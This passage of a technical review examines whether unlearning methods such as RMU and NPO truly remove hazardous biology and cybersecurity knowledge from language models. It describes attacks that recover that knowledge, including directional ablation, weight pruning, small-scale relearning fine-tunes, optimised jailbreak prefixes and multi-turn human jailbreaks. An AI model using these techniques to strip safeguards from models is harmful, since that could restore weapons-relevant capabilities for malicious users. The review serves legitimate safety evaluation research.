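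If that is right, removing the junk should bring back something close to the old activations. Arditi and Chughtai estimated its direction by averaging the difference between the two models' activations over a set of hazardous prompts, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. Directional ablation then deletes whatever part of an activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

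Here h is the activation, u is the junk direction scaled to length 1, and h·u is the distance that h extends along u.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, the original model produced (2, 1, 0) for some prompt, and u = (0, 0.6, 0.8). An RMU model that adds 50 units of junk along u produces (2, 1, 0) + (0, 30, 40) = (2, 31, 40). The distance along u is 31 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.8 = 50.6, and subtracting 50.6u leaves (2, 0.64, −0.48). This is close to the original activation but not identical, because 0.6 units of the original signal also lay along u and the ablation removed them with the junk. In a real model, an activation has thousands of numbers, so a single direction usually carries only a little of the signal.

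Now suppose that unlearning had also damaged the signal itself, so that the model produces (0.5, 1, 0) plus the same junk. Ablation removes the junk and gives (0.5, 0.64, −0.48), but it cannot restore the first component from 0.5 to 2. Arditi and Chughtai called adding junk shallow unlearning and damaging the signal deep unlearning.

On the real model, ablation restored about 71% of the lost accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. The model also became fluent again on hazardous prompts, though its answers were not always correct. For example, the original model had given a specific answer to one biology question, but the ablated model replied that no such thing was known.

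They took the missing 29% and 55% as a sign that RMU also works at a deeper level, and guessed at how. RMU's training changes what certain neurons write into the activations but not what activates those neurons. A neuron that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text may now write junk, and removing the junk doesn't restore the old contribution. Their first tests of this idea were inconclusive.

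The guess is plausible, but the gap that prompted it is weak evidence of deep unlearning. It shows only that one attack, developed in a few days, did not recover all of the lost accuracy.

### The WMDP team's replies

The WMDP team member who doubted, in a reply under the post, that RMU still counted as unlearning suggested calling it "circuit breaking" instead. Zou and colleagues had used that term for an extension of RMU to a wider range of harms. The commenter added that Fabien Roger, who later co-wrote the Deeb and Roger paper, had similarly restored WMDP scores by fine-tuning on a little unrelated text.

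A co-author of the note replied that refusal works like a classifier in front of an intact capability, while unlearning, or circuit breaking, is supposed to interfere with the capability itself.

The distinction between unlearning and refusal is useful, but RMU fits it badly. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU reacts strongly to keywords. Once a hazardous term appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations of every later token. An attacker who prevents this distortion finds most of the capability intact. That puts RMU closer to refusal by the author's definition.

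A later commenter linked to the new paper on TAR, a defense designed to withstand fine-tuning, and said its team had been working on the problem for months.

### The full study

Łucki and colleagues posted their study in late September 2024, about 205 days after the WMDP paper, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the unlearned model's weights and activations, and either had the original model or could make a substitute by fine-tuning the protection away.

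They counted unlearning as a failure if even one attack restored substantial accuracy, either without updating the weights or by training on data that shares little or no information with the removed knowledge. This is close to Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, in a form that an experimenter can check.

They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the RMU model that the WMDP team had released. They made the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), a general unlearning method that they adapted to hazardous knowledge. It lowers the probability of unwanted answers by minimising

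$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the unwanted answer y after the prompt x, π_ref is the same probability in the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With β set to 1 for illustration, the loss for one answer is 2 log(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the two probabilities. The loss starts at 1.39, when the models agree (r = 1), and falls to 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so further training can barely reduce it. The simpler methods, which only reward errors on the forget set, have no lower limit on their loss and can keep damaging the model. Łucki and colleagues still had to add a retain term, because NPO alone ruined the model's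 general abilities.

The third version was a control given ordinary refusal training through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. For hazardous questions, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected answer was the correct one. Łucki and colleagues restricted this training to the subjects the unlearning methods targeted, which makes the comparison fairer than one with a general-purpose chatbot.

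The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP biology questions. The unprotected Zephyr scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Directional ablation | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
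| Optimised prompt prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples restored 92% of its lost accuracy and lowered its general knowledge score (MMLU) by less than two points. Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated, but they came from the biology retain set, which covers the same science without the hazardous material. Still, ten such texts could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely.

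Łucki and colleagues accept that enough training can teach any model anything, but they argue that the examples contain too little to explain such a fast recovery.

Directional ablation gives the clearest result because it involves no training. When Łucki and colleagues tested Arditi and Chughtai's method, which removes a single direction, the RMU model recovered to 54.2%. This is a recovery fraction of 70% and agrees with Arditi and Chughtai's note. Łucki and colleagues then removed a separate direction at each layer and reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model. Removing directions at only the three layers that RMU had trained was enough for full recovery.

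A projection can only remove part of an activation, and a few directions can't encode the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must have been in the unlearned model's weights. For biology, then, the 29% that the July note attributed to deep unlearning was mostly due to the limits of the simpler attack.

An attacker would not always have the original model for comparison. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, using harmless text as the contrast, accuracy still rose to between 52.5% and 54.6%. The model lost some general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 57.1% to about 53%.

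The pruning attack deletes the weights that matter for the unlearned behaviour but for little else. These made up 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, 2.0% of the NPO model's and 2.4% of the refusal-trained model's. Setting so few weights to zero raised every model's accuracy by more than 10 points, even though it can't add biology knowledge to a model.

The cybersecurity results followed the same pattern. The original model scored 42.6% and the RMU model 27.7%. Directional ablation, pruning and fine-tuning on five examples each raised the RMU model's score to between 41.6% and 41.8%. Łucki and colleagues based their main conclusions on biology because the gap between the original and RMU models is smaller in cybersecurity, which makes those figures more volatile.

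### The prompt attack that had failed before

Li and colleagues had cited the failure of GCG, an automated search for jailbreak text, as evidence that unlearned knowledge could not be recovered. Łucki and colleagues changed the search's objective and placed the text before the question, where it can act before RMU's distortion begins. They ran the search on six questions, and the resulting text raised the RMU model's accuracy on the whole biology set from 29.9% to 53.9%. This fits Dang and colleagues' explanation that the original GCG stalled because it had no usable gradient.

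The prompt-search result seems less dependable than the others, though. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports a rerun of these attacks on an RMU model that scored 28.0% in biology beforehand. Directional ablation raised the score to 61.2% and pruning to 53.9%, close to the earlier figures, but the improved prompt search reached only 27.4%. The same search reached 41.3% on a variant, Adaptive RMU. An automated search can miss text that works, so the 27.4% doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does mean that an attacker can't count on finding such text.

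Łucki and colleagues also slightly altered the spelling of the questions. Alterations at random places hardly changed the score. When they used the model's activations to choose the places, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The altered questions also raised the accuracy of the Mixtral RMU model by up to 29%, though they had not been designed for it. Finding the right places requires access to a model's internals, but anyone with the altered text can paste it into any chat window.

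A higher WMDP score did not always mean a more useful model, because WMDP grades only the chosen letter, even if the model would go on to write nonsense. Some prefixes raised the score but left the model's prose unusable. Others produced confident, readable answers that were often wrong. Across 24 prefixes, those that produced the most fluent text did not reliably produce the most correct answers. A score of 53.9% shows that the knowledge survived, but a person chatting with the attacked model might have got much less help than that number suggests. Judging a jailbreak by whether the reply sounds cooperative is also unreliable, since a fluent reply can be wrong.

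### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Fine-tuning, ablation, pruning and the prompt attack each left the RMU model with a higher biology score than the refusal-trained model, so an attacker with the weights would have recovered more biology knowledge from the unlearned model. This is the main support for Łucki and colleagues' claim that unlearning had shown no practical advantage over refusal training.

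Their comparison does not account for how much each method reduced the model's general ability. RMU lowered its MMLU score by one point, NPO by six and DPO by more than eight. NPO and DPO may have been more resistant partly because they did more general damage, since a model that has lost some of its ordinary biology knowledge has less for an attack to restore. The study's results are consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that RMU lowers WMDP scores with little loss of general ability.

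Li and colleagues' finding that probes fail on RMU also held up. Łucki and colleagues used a related technique, the logit lens, which treats each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and checks which answer letter they make most likely. Its accuracy was little better than guessing at every layer of the RMU model, but reached 48.2% on the refusal-trained model. Li and colleagues had concluded from their probes that RMU does more than mask the information. That conclusion did not hold up, because ablation recovered all the answers that the logit lens had failed to find in the same model.

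NPO resisted the attacks best overall, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deep unlearning in it, but the evidence is mixed. No attack in the table took the NPO model above 52.7%, yet training on 1,000 harmless examples restored its full score, so much of the knowledge had probably survived there too. For cybersecurity, removing directions at every layer cut the NPO model's MMLU score to 25.6%, which is too much damage for that attack to show whether the knowledge was still in the model.

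The format of a prompt also affected the results. Chat models normally receive prompts wrapped in markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A DPO model trained only with these markers scored 28.7% with them and 46.8% without them, so testing it only with the markers would have made the protection look far stronger than it was. Łucki and colleagues therefore mixed the formats in training and repeated their attacks in both. The results for RMU barely changed. With the markers, ablation gave 63.0% and fine-tuning on five examples gave 60.3%.

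### What prompts alone could recover

The attacks on weights and activations refute the claim that RMU removes knowledge, but testing the claim about closed models requires an attacker who can only send prompts.

In November 2024, Doshi and Stickland's *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* tested RMU and LLMU, an older method that RMU had outperformed in the WMDP paper, with altered prompts. They put five solved questions before the real one, translated the questions, recast them as poems or conversations, replaced technical terms with ordinary words, or added filler text. They reported that simple rewording could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

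The tenfold gains came from models unlearned with LLMU and depend on how Doshi and Stickland scored the answers. They counted a question as wrong if the model failed to answer it, so a model that mostly produced gibberish scored far below the 25% expected from guessing. LLMU's largest relative gain, on cybersecurity with a Llama model, was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing.

For the released RMU model, the best prompt doubled the biology score from 14.6% to 29.3% and raised the cybersecurity score from 10.6% to 24.1%. Both final scores are close to chance, even though Doshi and Stickland picked the most successful prompt after the fact, which tends to make an attack look stronger than it is. The biology score rose because the model answered more questions, and the prompt didn't give it much access to the unlearned knowledge. The model answered about 37% of the plain biology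 questions and got 39% of those right. With the questions in Hindi, it answered about 91% and got only 32% of those right.

RMU leaked more when it was used to remove biology as a whole, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. The best prompt raised a Llama RMU model's score from 13.6% to 37.6%, which is clearly above chance but still far from the 69.6% it scored before unlearning.

Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned the models on general web text, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The released RMU model's biology score rose to 65.7%, almost the 66.3% that the original model scored in their tests. This result differed greatly from what they got by prompting the same RMU model.

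In the workshop paper *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to eight methods and three model families. To deal with the counting problem, they scored every reply in the wrong format at 25%, the expected score from guessing. They also recorded which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, whatever it wrote. The two measures agreed closely, so refusals and malformed replies did not generally conceal correct answers.

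RMU again withstood the rewordings, none of which changed its accuracy much, and its general abilities stayed near those of the original model. Probes found nothing useful in its activations, with or without the altered prompts. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), an unlearning method from October 2024, scored around 30% on plain questions, about the same as RMU. When Jang and colleagues put a passage of Hindi filler text before the question, ELM scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The filler therefore recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy without any access to the weights. It also made probes on the ELM model accurate. The researchers could not say why Hindi worked so well, but suggested that the way the model splits the text into tokens might disrupt what it had learned to suppress.

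Four other methods, including RepNoise and TAR, resisted the prompts too, but those models had lost general ability. Jang and colleagues warn that some of the resistance may just reflect weaker models.

They go too far when they say that RMU successfully removed the knowledge. Their data show that 40% of the RMU model's replies were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct, well above chance. Some knowledge may have been getting through, or the model may have answered in the right format only on milder questions that RMU had barely affected. In any case, Łucki and colleagues had already used ablation to recover all of the knowledge from an RMU version of the same Zephyr model. Resistance to prompts is useful to a provider, but it doesn't show what knowledge remains in the weights.

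These prompt tests also applied fixed rewordings to every question, whereas human testers can adapt to a model's replies. In August 2024, less than six months after the WMDP paper and a month before Łucki and colleagues' study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported what experienced human testers could get out of an RMU model through conversation. The paper came mainly from the company Scale AI, and its first author, Nathaniel Li, was also first author of the WMDP paper.

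The researchers turned 43 WMDP biology questions into open-ended ones. The testers saw only a chat window and had no technical background in biosecurity. They spent 240 hours, or about five and a half hours per question. Their success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack and 25.6 points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, or roughly 17 and 11 more questions. Two of the six attacks had access to the model's weights. About 86% of the testers' successful attempts needed more than one turn.

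This is the most direct evidence against the claim that customers of a closed model can't extract the unlearned knowledge. However, the sample is small, and people graded the answers by hand. The testers also chose which questions to work on, and could have given the model hints without meaning to during long conversations. Li, Han and colleagues found the RMU model harder to break than any of the refusal-based defenses they tested, even with unlimited time per question, but suspected that testers with training in biology would have done better. A determined customer could recover some of the knowledge by talking to the model for hours, while someone with the weights could recover nearly all of it with ten short texts.

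## Relearning from small amounts of text: recovery or new teaching?

A model that answers well after a fine-tuning attack may have recovered knowledge that unlearning left in its weights, or it may have learned the answers from the attacker's text. Only recovery counts against the unlearning method. The ten short texts that undid RMU were too few to teach the answers, but other attacks use more text, and text closer to the questions.

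Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to distinguish recovery from new teaching by leaving the answers out of the training text. They posted the paper in June 2024, three to four months (88 to 117 days) after the WMDP paper and about a month before the note on directional ablation. Theirs was the first relearning study on WMDP from outside the benchmark's own team. They later revised the paper, so some of its results may date from after June.

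### Training text without the answers

The attacker in this study can fine-tune the unlearned model, either on private hardware or through a provider's fine-tuning service. The attacker has at most part of the forget set and, unlike the attacker in Łucki and colleagues' study, cannot use the original model.

Hu and colleagues considered two kinds of training text. In some experiments, the attacker had a piece of the forget set that did not contain the tested facts. In the others, the attacker had only public text on the same general subject.

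For WMDP they used public text. They first unlearned biology and cybersecurity from two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, with five methods:

- Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on the forget set and does nothing else.
- Gradient difference also trains the model to keep predicting the retain set well.
- KL minimisation holds the model's predictions on other text close to those of the original model.
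- NPO is the method that Łucki and colleagues later attacked alongside RMU.
- SCRUB is the image-classifier method that had done badly in the WMDP paper.

GPT-4 used public articles to help write the attack text, which gave general background on the subjects of 15 test questions. In a second pass, a language model removed passages that contained an answer. Hu and colleagues then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the four answer options, and a language model graded the written replies from 1 to 10.

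The model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 1.27 before the attack and 6.2 after it. In another set of experiments, Hu and colleagues unlearned Zephyr with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The original model scored 5.92. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered this to between 1 and 1.67, and the attack raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2, recovering 83% to 85% of the lost score.

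These grades measure how relevant and useful a reply looks, not whether it is correct. Many of the unlearned models' replies were strings of repeated fragments, so part of the rise in grades comes from the relearned models writing readable English again. But fluency did not guarantee a good grade. One relearned model wrote a long, readable reply that misunderstood the question, and the grader gave it a 1.

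A multiple-choice test gives firmer evidence, because the model only has to prefer the right letter. Hu and colleagues varied the attack text for a model unlearned by gradient ascent:

| Attack text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General background in German | 43.8% |
| General background in English | 47.8% |

Training on gibberish had no effect, so disturbing the weights isn't enough for the attack to work. The German text worked almost as well as the English, so the model probably hadn't just picked up phrases that recur in the test. Because the comparison leaves out fluent text on an unrelated subject, it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the subject.

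One relearning attack on RMU restored most of the model's multiple-choice accuracy but little of its ability to write answers. The original Zephyr model answered 51.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, the RMU model 30.9%, and the relearned model 48.1%, a recovery fraction of 83%. The same attack raised the grade for written replies only from 1.89 to 2.24, or 9% of the way back to the original model's 5.92. Most replies were still one token repeated over and over, so an attacker would have got almost no usable prose. A variant that used knowledge of which layer RMU had altered raised the grade to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy was only 40.3%.

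Hu and colleagues point out that their attack changes the weights but not the prompt. A provider who screens prompts could therefore still block the question, but someone running downloaded weights faces no such screening.

### Names the training text never mentioned

The case for recovery is clearer in the Harry Potter experiments, because it is easy to check that a name is missing from a text. Lynch and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model on excerpts from the first three novels. Hu and colleagues object that those excerpts directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

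They first trained a Llama 2 model on the novels, quizzes and fan discussions, then unlearned the material with Eldan and Russinovich's method of substituting generic words. To attack the unlearned model, they retrained it on excerpts from one of the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". They then tested it with questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", and the relearned model gave the right name. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases if the unlearning had been light, and less often if it had gone on longer. More retraining did not always help the attacker, and after four times as many training steps the model answered "Dolores Umbridge".

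In another experiment, they had a Llama 2 chat model memorise eight paragraphs of the fifth Harry Potter novel and then unlearned those paragraphs. They then trained the model on a short GPT-4 essay about Harry, Ron and Hermione that contained nothing from the paragraphs. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the relearned model reproduced significantly more of the second half than the unlearned model did, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. It completed some sentences word for word. The essay could not have taught the model that wording, so those sentences must have survived in the weights.

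The cleanest control comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whose books no model can know from ordinary training. For each of ten authors, Hu and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on material that mentioned one book, then asked it for the others. The retrained model produced a correct title for up to 40% of the authors in one comparison. A model that had never seen TOFU scored 0% after training on the same text.

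Their explanation starts from the way unlearning methods score a passage. Most of them add up a penalty over its tokens:

$$L_u(x,w) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell_u(x_i \mid x_{<i}, w)$$

Here x is a passage from the forget set, w the model's weights, and ℓ_u the penalty for predicting the token x_i from the tokens before it. Training on this loss makes each token less likely at its position in the passage, but it doesn't necessarily break the links between tokens, so a model that relearns the first of two linked tokens may also recover the second.

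To test this, they had Llama 2 memorise lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared, and prompted it with 100 new lists ending in "Anthony". After the longest retraining, the model produced "Mark" in 100% of trials if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, 97% if five times, 23% if three times and 0% if once. The 0% result shows that the model was not merely guessing a popular name.

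How often retraining restored the pair depended on the text used. English text that ended in "Anthony" restored it every time, lists of women's names in 20% of the trials, and gibberish in 9%. Japanese text that ended in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, so including the linked word was not enough by itself.

These experiments are all limited because Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on the name lists, the novel's paragraphs and the invented authors shortly before unlearning that material. Knowledge learned that way may behave differently from knowledge learned from many sources during a model's original training, as most hazardous knowledge is.

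### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

WMDP tests that second kind of knowledge, so it is harder to show that the attack text isn't teaching the model something new. A filter can delete stated answers from the text, but the remaining background may still help a model rule out wrong options. TOFU allowed a comparison with a model that had never known the facts. The same comparison for biology would require training a large model from scratch without the relevant texts, which Deeb and Roger consider too expensive to be practical.

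Their alternative, published in October 2024, uses facts that are independent of each other. They unlearn a whole collection of facts, split it at random into a training part T and a test part V, and retrain the unlearned model on T alone, an attack they call "retraining on T". Knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second was still in the weights.

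The attack exploits the fact that unlearning treated both parts alike. If it only made the model reluctant to give such answers, then training the model to give the answers in T should weaken the reluctance in general, and V should come back too. If unlearning had removed the facts, the model would learn T afresh and stay near guessing on V. Deeb and Roger state the aim of unlearning as a contest between a developer and an attacker:

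$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

The facts to be unlearned are split into two parts, T and V. The developer uses a procedure U to unlearn both parts from the original weights θ. The attacker sees only T and picks the attack that recovers the most of V. The best procedure, U*, minimizes how much of V this attacker recovers, averaged over different ways of splitting the facts.

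They tested this on four sets of multiple-choice questions, each of which meets the requirement of independence in a different way:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century took place.
- MMLU, the general academic test, is sorted into broad categories that share little content, with some categories for T and another for V.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Deeb and Roger dropped questions that test a skill and questions that resemble one another.
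- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, which they first had to teach the model.

In each case they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

Most of the experiments used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. Gradient difference and RMU were effective at lowering accuracy, and random incorrect answer was less effective. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for all three methods. Among models that had kept at least 95% of their general accuracy, the lowest recovery rate was 88%. Deeb and Roger also retrained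 the Zephyr RMU model that the WMDP team had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

A smaller version of the objection is that retraining on 628 multiple-choice questions might make any model better at multiple choice. Comparing against the original model retrained the same way removes this concern, because the retraining would help the original just as much.

Random Birthdays directly tests whether retraining on T teaches the answers to V. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Invented birthdays have little to do with biosecurity, but they avoid a weakness of WMDP-Deduped, which is closely related to biosecurity. Its questions are not guaranteed to be independent, because Deeb and Roger had to judge independence by how similar two questions looked. The attack succeeded on both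 datasets.

Stronger unlearning did not help much. On Years, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates even after RMU was strengthened until general accuracy fell to 25%. So the need to protect general ability does not explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

They also tested their attack on a harder case. A model might hide one person's birthday while still giving another's, so training it to reveal some birthdays might not affect the rest. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which guaranteed that the knowledge was still in the model. Accuracy fell to 32% on the unlearned birthdays and was 72% on the others. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 92%, a recovery fraction of 91%.

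The design works only for separate facts, so it cannot test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. Deeb and Roger concede that it might miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. They also report the best result from a range of training settings, which makes the attack look slightly stronger than a single run would. None of these limits provides another explanation for the recovered birthdays, so the objection that the attack taught the facts anew fails for the methods they tested.

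### When the test itself teaches

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a more general criticism, *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. In it, Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that claims of shallow unlearning often rest on faulty tests. Some tests put substantial new information into the model. The results also differ significantly between tasks, and many depend on spurious correlations, patterns that happen to track the answer without reflecting knowledge of it. They conclude that current tests may overstate or understate the success of unlearning. They propose that tests add as little information as possible and take into account the task people will use the model for.

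The objection that retraining taught the model new material applies most clearly to Lynch and colleagues, who retrained on thousands of sentences from the novels they were asking about. It may also apply to the WMDP team's own relearning test, if that test used the forget set. It applies less to Hu and colleagues' WMDP result, because of the filter, and still less to their TOFU result, because of the control. Deeb and Roger designed their test to address this objection. It hardly applies to directional ablation and pruning, which only remove something from the model.

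One later experiment measures the effect. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, retrained unlearned models on TOFU, including the forgotten answers themselves, and did the same to a reference model that had never seen those answers. They measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer y the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k_{\min}}{|y|}$$

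Here k_min is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.7.

| Passes through the attack text | Never saw the answers | Unlearned with RMU | Unlearned with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 |
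| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

The reference model had learned almost nothing after one pass, so the RMU model's jump to 0.461 was recovery. After ten passes the reference model had reached 0.365, so new teaching could account for much of the NPO model's regained score. Feng and colleagues' warning therefore matters most for attacks that train on the forgotten text itself for many passes. A reference model reveals this problem, but training one is too expensive for most studies of hazardous knowledge.

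The objection about tasks applies more widely. In Hu and colleagues' main attack on RMU, the recovery fraction was 83% on multiple choice and 9% on written replies, so the unlearning looks mostly undone on one test and nearly intact on the other. Łucki and colleagues had found the same gap with their prompt prefixes. Deeb and Roger tested only multiple choice. Their results establish, as intended, that the answers were in the weights, but not that an attacker could have got a useful explanation out of the model.

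Spurious correlations are harder to tie to a particular earlier result, but multiple-choice questions are an obvious place to look for them, because the wording of the options can reveal the answer to a model that knows little. Random birth years contain no such clues, and accuracy on that set also recovered. Feng and colleagues make a good case against trusting any single relearning score, but the tests using birthdays and invented books already meet most of their conditions.

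### How closely related the text must be

Published results seem to conflict on whether fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's biology score with ten texts that they called unrelated, but two studies from 2026 report that unrelated or indirect text recovered little or nothing. If unrelated text is enough, attackers have less work to do than if they need text close to the removed subject, and innocent fine-tuning, by a hospital or a software company for instance, could bring hazardous knowledge back by accident.

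The first is Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*. They studied two relatives of RMU on Zephyr-7B. Where RMU replaces the activation on hazardous text with a fixed target, representational addition (RAd) keeps the original activation and adds a large vector to it:

$$h_{\text{target}} = h_0 + c\,v$$

Here h_0 is the original activation, c is a scale, and v is either a random direction or one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. Representational ablation (RAb) removes the activation's component along v. Fine-tuning on a few texts from the forget set, or on harmless texts from the same field, fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text, in samples of five to 1,000 texts, did not.

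Wikipedia was an unusually weak choice of attack text here because the retain set also came from Wikipedia. Unlearning had already trained these models to behave normally on such text, so further training on it would have changed them little.

In the same paper, the RAd model with a random direction had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, and scored 26.8% in biology, against 63.9% for the original model. Training on five biology texts from the forget set raised this to 59.0%, and training on five cybersecurity texts raised it to 58.1%. Cybersecurity texts don't teach biology, so the likelier explanation is that both kinds of text triggered the added vector, and that training on either taught the model to stop adding it. If so, the training text has to resemble what the model learned to react to, but it doesn't have to resemble the question.

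With the concept vectors for sentiment and refusal, however, the five cybersecurity texts raised the biology score by less than two points.

Łucki and colleagues' result fits the same explanation. Their ten harmless texts came from the biology retain set, and RMU reacts strongly to keywords. RMU's retain text was Wikipedia, so the model had not been trained to behave normally on ordinary biology. The ten texts were related to the subject, in the terms of *Beyond forgetting*, and both papers found that such text works for relearning.

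In the second study, *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues conclude from one comparison that an attack's strength comes from access to the forgotten examples. They attacked an RMU version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU. Its extraction strength was 0.035 before the attack, 0.039 after retraining on the retain set, 0.037 after retraining on a paraphrase of the forget set, and 0.461 after retraining on the forget and retain sets together.

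But the original forget set, used alone, left it at 0.038. No text could be more closely related, so a lack of relatedness can't explain why the other attacks failed. The forget set is small, so one pass through it gives the model few training steps. The combined set gave the model both the forgotten answers and many more steps, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Other results in the paper also suggest the opposite. Training on the retain set alone raised extraction strength from 0.056 to 0.291 for a different RMU version of the same model. It also raised the score of an RMU version of Zephyr on WMDP cybersecurity questions from 27.0% to 42.4%. The original model had scored 44.6%, so the recovery fraction was 88%. The retain set that WMDP supplies for cybersecurity is ordinary computing text, so the attack text was probably harmless but related to the subject.

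| Unlearned model | Attack text | WMDP score before and after | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, in Łucki and colleagues | Ten harmless biology texts | 29.9% → 61.6% (biology) | 64.4% |
| RMU, in Doshi and Stickland | General web text | 14.6% → 65.7% (biology) | 66.3% |
| RMU, in Chen and colleagues | Retain set | 27.0% → 42.4% (cybersecurity) | 44.6% |
| RAd with a random direction, in *Beyond forgetting* | Five cybersecurity texts from the forget set | 26.8% → 58.1% (biology) | 63.9% |
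| RAd and RAb, in *Beyond forgetting* | Wikipedia text | No recovery (biology) | 63.9% |

All the models in the table are versions of Zephyr-7B, so the main differences are the method and the text. Doshi and Stickland's result with general web text is the exception. Such text includes some medicine and computing, which may have been enough to set off RMU's reaction. Their attack may also have involved more training, or RMU could be more fragile than RAd. Nobody has yet tested both methods with the same amounts of the same unrelated texts.

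Chen and colleagues offer a reason why the method should matter. In a linear layer, training changes each weight in proportion to the activation feeding into it. A weight that is active only on forgotten material therefore hardly changes while the model trains on other text, so an edit to it survives. The methods that change nearly all the weights they target also alter many that ordinary text uses, and training on ordinary text can change those back.

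They used this idea to build forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets to zero the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. On the same tenth of TOFU, training on the forget and retain sets together raised extraction strength from 0.062 to 0.121 for FRP and from 0.056 to 0.701 for RMU. But the FRP model scored 0.408 on the benchmark's scale of general usefulness, compared with 0.577 for the RMU model and 0.593 for the reference model, which had never seen the forgotten answers. After ten passes through the attack text, the FRP model's extraction strength reached 0.752, about twice the reference model's 0.365.

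For RMU, training on harmless text from the same field is enough to undo the unlearning, and the one full test of general web text suggests that the text may not even need to come from that field. Training on Wikipedia text did not undo RAd or RAb, but that is not evidence that those methods removed any knowledge. Directional ablation brought the RAd models back to between 62.5% and 63.8% in biology, almost exactly the original model's score.

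## RepNoise and TAR: two defenses trained to survive fine-tuning

Li and colleagues admitted in March 2024 that retraining undid their method, and asked others to work on the problem. Two defenses against retraining appeared later that year, RepNoise (Representation Noising) in May and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in August. With both, the developer alters the model before releasing it, hoping that later training on harmful text will fail or at least take much longer.

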